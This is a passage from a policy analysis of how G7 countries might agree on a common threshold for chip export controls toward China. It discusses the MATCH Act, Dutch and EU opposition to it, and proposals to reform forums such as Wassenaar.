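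SIPRI notes that China now has a far more detailed picture of which foreign companies depend on its products, presumably in part from the licence applications these controls require. China could use that knowledge to choose its next targets. The G7 countries have no equivalent shared picture of their own exports to China because they don't pool their licence data.

In October 2025 China set its own chip threshold, announcing that it would decide case by case on exports of rare earths for making logic chips at 14nm or below, or memory chips with 256 or more layers. It suspended the rule the following month, after a truce with the United States. The American definition of an advanced-node logic chip starts at almost the same node, so Chinese and American officials may be closer to a common definition of an advanced chip than the G7 is in its statements.

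Retaliation affects small countries most when they act alone. Dutch officials have pressed for an EU-wide approach partly because they didn't want the Netherlands to be the only obvious target. A common threshold would reduce this risk because China would find it harder to punish every member at once. But the members would first need to trust each other to share the losses, and the G7's 2023 platform on economic coercion provides for consultation but not compensation.

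SIPRI warns the G7 countries against using their own controls as leverage in response to China's minerals controls, because doing so would risk further retaliation and more harm to supply chains. A restriction that China sees as such a response could also be harder to defend as a security measure.

### Why no existing forum fits

The Wassenaar Arrangement has the technical staff and the common control list that a threshold would need, but Russia can block any addition. According to SIPRI, several major proposals have failed there since 2022. Members have no agreed procedure for expelling one another, and creating one would require Russia's consent.

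Removing Russia would leave other obstacles. SIPRI points out that negotiations over new entries can be lengthy even without a Russian veto. India, Turkey, South Africa and Mexico are also members, and any of them could object to a limit plainly meant for China. The arrangement's controls apply to all destinations, so it has no obvious way to adopt a control for a single country.

The EU's treaties give it power over trade policy but leave national security to its member states. The European Commission takes part in G7 meetings but can't grant or refuse export licences. The Dutch government can, but it has no seat of its own at the G7, so a G7 agreement on lithography machines would depend heavily on a government that had not negotiated it. The EU can add a common threshold to its own export control list, but only with support from member states with very different interests.

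The OECD's purpose is economic, and its founding convention commits members to expanding world trade on a "multilateral, non-discriminatory basis", which fits poorly with a rule designed to keep chips from China. Its members would also have to agree to any formal decision, and many of them make no advanced chips and have little reason to provoke China.

Numerical limits may still be possible. Since 1978, a group of OECD countries has followed common limits on the loans governments use to support their exporters, including maximum repayment periods and minimum interest rates. Participants notify each other about certain offers, and the OECD Secretariat provides administrative support. The arrangement is voluntary, although the EU has written it into law. The OECD therefore already hosts an arrangement similar in form to a common threshold with notifications. But export subsidies cost every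 participating government money, so all of them could gain from a limit, whereas a chip threshold would impose most of its costs on a few companies and countries.

### American policy since 2025

Any of these forums would also need the United States to take part, but its interest has declined. In March 2025, the Commerce Department reportedly restricted staff travel to Wassenaar meetings and "significantly curtailed staff-level engagement with foreign governments", according to SIPRI. Technical officials do most of the work on a control list, so ministers can't easily replace them.

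The Trump administration has also used export controls in trade negotiations. In May 2025 it required licences for sales of chip design software to China, then dropped the requirement in July after China agreed to resume licensing exports of rare earth magnets to American companies. An ally that had copied the rule would have lost about five weeks of sales and had no say in the deal that ended the rule. The administration also let Nvidia sell the H20 to China in return for 15% of the revenue, and later the H200 for 25%, which makes it harder to argue that these chips are too dangerous to sell.

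The United States has also tightened its controls irregularly. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* says that the Biden administration updated its chip controls every year, and that the annual updates stopped when Trump returned to office. The November 2026 rule on remote access was a significant new restriction, but it came after nearly two years in which allies could not easily tell where American policy was heading.

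Allies can object that the United States allows H200 sales to China while asking the Netherlands to stop selling older lithography machines. The two policies could be consistent, since selling finished chips may keep Chinese companies dependent on Nvidia, while selling machines helps them replace it. But this argument works only if the chips themselves do little harm, which many members of Congress don't believe. The lawmakers behind the MATCH Act and the AI Overwatch Act want to restrict both chips and machines, which is a more consistent request to make of allies than the administration's.

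The United States has good reasons to act first. Long negotiations give Chinese companies time to stockpile, and a single member can block the result in a consensus forum. By restricting its own companies before asking others to follow, the United States also shows that it is willing to accept losses. This approach has worked before. Japan and the Netherlands had new rules in force within a year of the October 2022 controls, and the Netherlands later adopted the American limit for older immersion machines. The April version of the US House of Representatives' *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (MATCH Act, 2026) also notes that the United States and its allies now have an advantage in the equipment and software for making advanced chips. If that advantage is temporary, a slow agreement could come too late to use it.

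The same history also shows the limits of pressure, because the Dutch government regained control over ASML's licences in return. An ally that expects no such benefit has more reason to resist, and its companies have more reason to remove American parts from their products. Removing them would take years for a product as complicated as a lithography machine, but it would permanently weaken the legal basis for American claims over foreign goods.

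### How the MATCH Act would work

The Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act, or MATCH Act, appeared in Congress in April 2026 with support from both parties. As introduced, it had three main parts, according to Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion*:

- a ban on exports of deep ultraviolet (DUV) lithography systems, which include immersion machines, to anywhere in China
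- restrictions on five Chinese chip companies that the law would name
- a period of 150 days for allies to adopt equivalent controls, after which the United States would extend its authority over foreign-made equipment.

The last part makes the bill a substitute for a common agreement. An ally could avoid the extension by changing its own law in time, so formally it would still make the decision itself. The Centre for European Reform explains that if the ally refused, a company that kept selling to China would lose access to American components and intellectual property. The threat is serious for ASML, which makes the light sources for its DUV machines in San Diego. Darroch adds that the bill would stop ASML from servicing machines it has already sold to Chinese customers.

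The ban would cover all immersion machines for one country, so the overlay limits for those machines would matter much less. A ban is easier to enforce than the limits, but it would also cover machines that factories use for ordinary chips.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill on 22 April, and it has 19 Republican and nine Democratic co-sponsors in the House, according to AIP's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act of 2026* (2026). Lawmakers have since rewritten parts of it, so some details from April, including the 150 days, may have changed. By July, its supporters planned to attach it to the annual defence bill, along with the AI Overwatch Act and the Chip Security Act, according to a news report republished by the Office of Senator Banks, *Tech* (2026). That plan improved the bill's chances, because Congress has passed a defence bill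 every year for more than 50 years.

On 3 December, Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the final approval needed to attach the three bills, according to Faisal. The negotiated text, the US House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), is dated 8 December. It includes all three bills, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026), which cites Bloomberg. Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026) reports that the text was due before the House Rules Committee on 9 December, with final votes in both chambers to follow.

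Bloomberg expected Congress to pass the controls within days. The Centre for European Reform is more cautious, noting that supporters could still lack the votes or Trump could veto the legislation. Even if it passes, the Commerce Department would have some discretion over how strictly to apply it, which matters a great deal to ASML.

### The European response

The Dutch government has opposed the US bill on chip exports to China since at least June, when the trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, met the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, and members of Congress. *Dutch official presses US lawmakers over China chip export bill* (Sterling and Alper, Reuters) reported that the bill would create ways to coerce allies into aligning with American controls. Sjoerdsma said the Netherlands shared American concerns about sensitive technology, so the dispute was mainly over who should decide on controls.

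The Netherlands joined Pax Silica the same month, partly to persuade Congress that it was a reliable partner and that ASML needed no further restrictions, but this doesn't seem to have worked. The Pax Silica declaration is political and contains no technical commitments, so it gave Congress little to compare with its own rules.

Opposition grew as the vote approached. On 26 November, Sjoerdsma told the Dutch parliament that the restrictions went "far, far too far" and that ASML might be unable to do any business in China (Quell, *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales*, 2026). Four days later, EU trade ministers met in Brussels and discussed transatlantic trade by video with Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative (Council of the EU, *Foreign Affairs Council (Trade)*, 2026). Around the time of this meeting, Šefčovič defended the EU's controls and said that allies should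 agree on controls rather than impose them. *Netherlands wins EU backing against US MATCH Act* (The Hague Insider, 2026) reports that major EU countries and the Commission backed the Dutch, and that Brussels was preparing for a possible trade confrontation.

On 2 December the Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten, called the US MATCH Act "extremely unwise" alongside the French president, Emmanuel Macron, in Paris, according to The Hague Insider's *Dutch Prime Minister Jetten calls US MATCH Act chip restrictions 'extremely unwise'* (2026). As G7 president, France could have raised the bill with the other members, but no G7 statement on it has appeared. The G7 would have struggled to write one because its members include both the United States, which is proposing the law, and three of the EU states affected by it.

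Sjoerdsma then cut short a visit to Qatar to spend two days lobbying in Washington. "The Netherlands decides its own export control policy," he said, according to Darroch. This is a strong argument against American pressure, but it would also apply to a binding G7 threshold, because a government that accepts a common limit gives up some control over its own policy, even if it helped to choose the limit.

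### Proposals for reform

The most ambitious proposal is Rogowsky's alliance, which would have common lists, shared licence data and a standing system for updating controls. Members could leave Russia out and invite the governments that matter most for chips, including the Netherlands, South Korea and Taiwan. One precedent is CoCom, the committee through which the United States and its allies controlled exports to the Soviet bloc from 1949 to 1994. It kept common lists, and members generally needed each other's consent for exceptions. But CoCom's members largely agreed on the military threat they faced, and they traded far less with the Soviet Union than they now do with China.

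SIPRI notes that earlier proposals for alternatives to the existing regimes have gained little support. Sharing licence data would be particularly hard, since allies have seen the United States use its controls in trade talks and might worry about how it would use information on their exporters. A smaller alliance limited to equipment would be more realistic than one that also covered chips, because there are few main equipment suppliers and they already have similar rules.

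Institut Montaigne's proposal to use the G7 as a coordinator would require less of members, who would start by pooling intelligence and keep control over licences. This could help them prepare for Chinese retaliation, because the G7 could work out in advance which members and companies China was likely to target and who else could supply them with minerals. It would do little in the short term to bring about a common threshold. The United States could put chip controls on the agenda during its 2027 G7 presidency, but other members would reasonably ask why they should negotiate if Congress had already set the terms.

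Mark Bromley and Giovanna Maletta of SIPRI would prefer to repair the existing regimes. They want the United States to re-engage, and the EU and middle powers such as Australia to keep coordinating through the regimes and avoid using controls for coercion. Their best evidence is that Wassenaar is still useful for discussion, as it was for the quantum and chip controls that several members later adopted nationally. Members could also discuss a limit on total processing performance (TPP) there and adopt it nationally, without a formal Wassenaar decision.

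They also suggest reviewing China's old applications to join Wassenaar and two of the other regimes, though they accept that this would be very difficult now. Membership might encourage China to bring its minerals controls closer to international standards. But China is the main target of the American thresholds for AI chips, and membership would give it a veto over any common threshold for them.

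The Centre for European Reform recommends a direct deal between the EU and the United States, arguing that Europe's harder line on China leaves more room for agreement. Such a deal would include the Netherlands and avoid Russia's veto and the OECD's economic mandate. But it would leave out Japan, whose toolmakers could then supply some of what European companies had stopped selling, so the two sides would need a matching agreement with Tokyo almost immediately.
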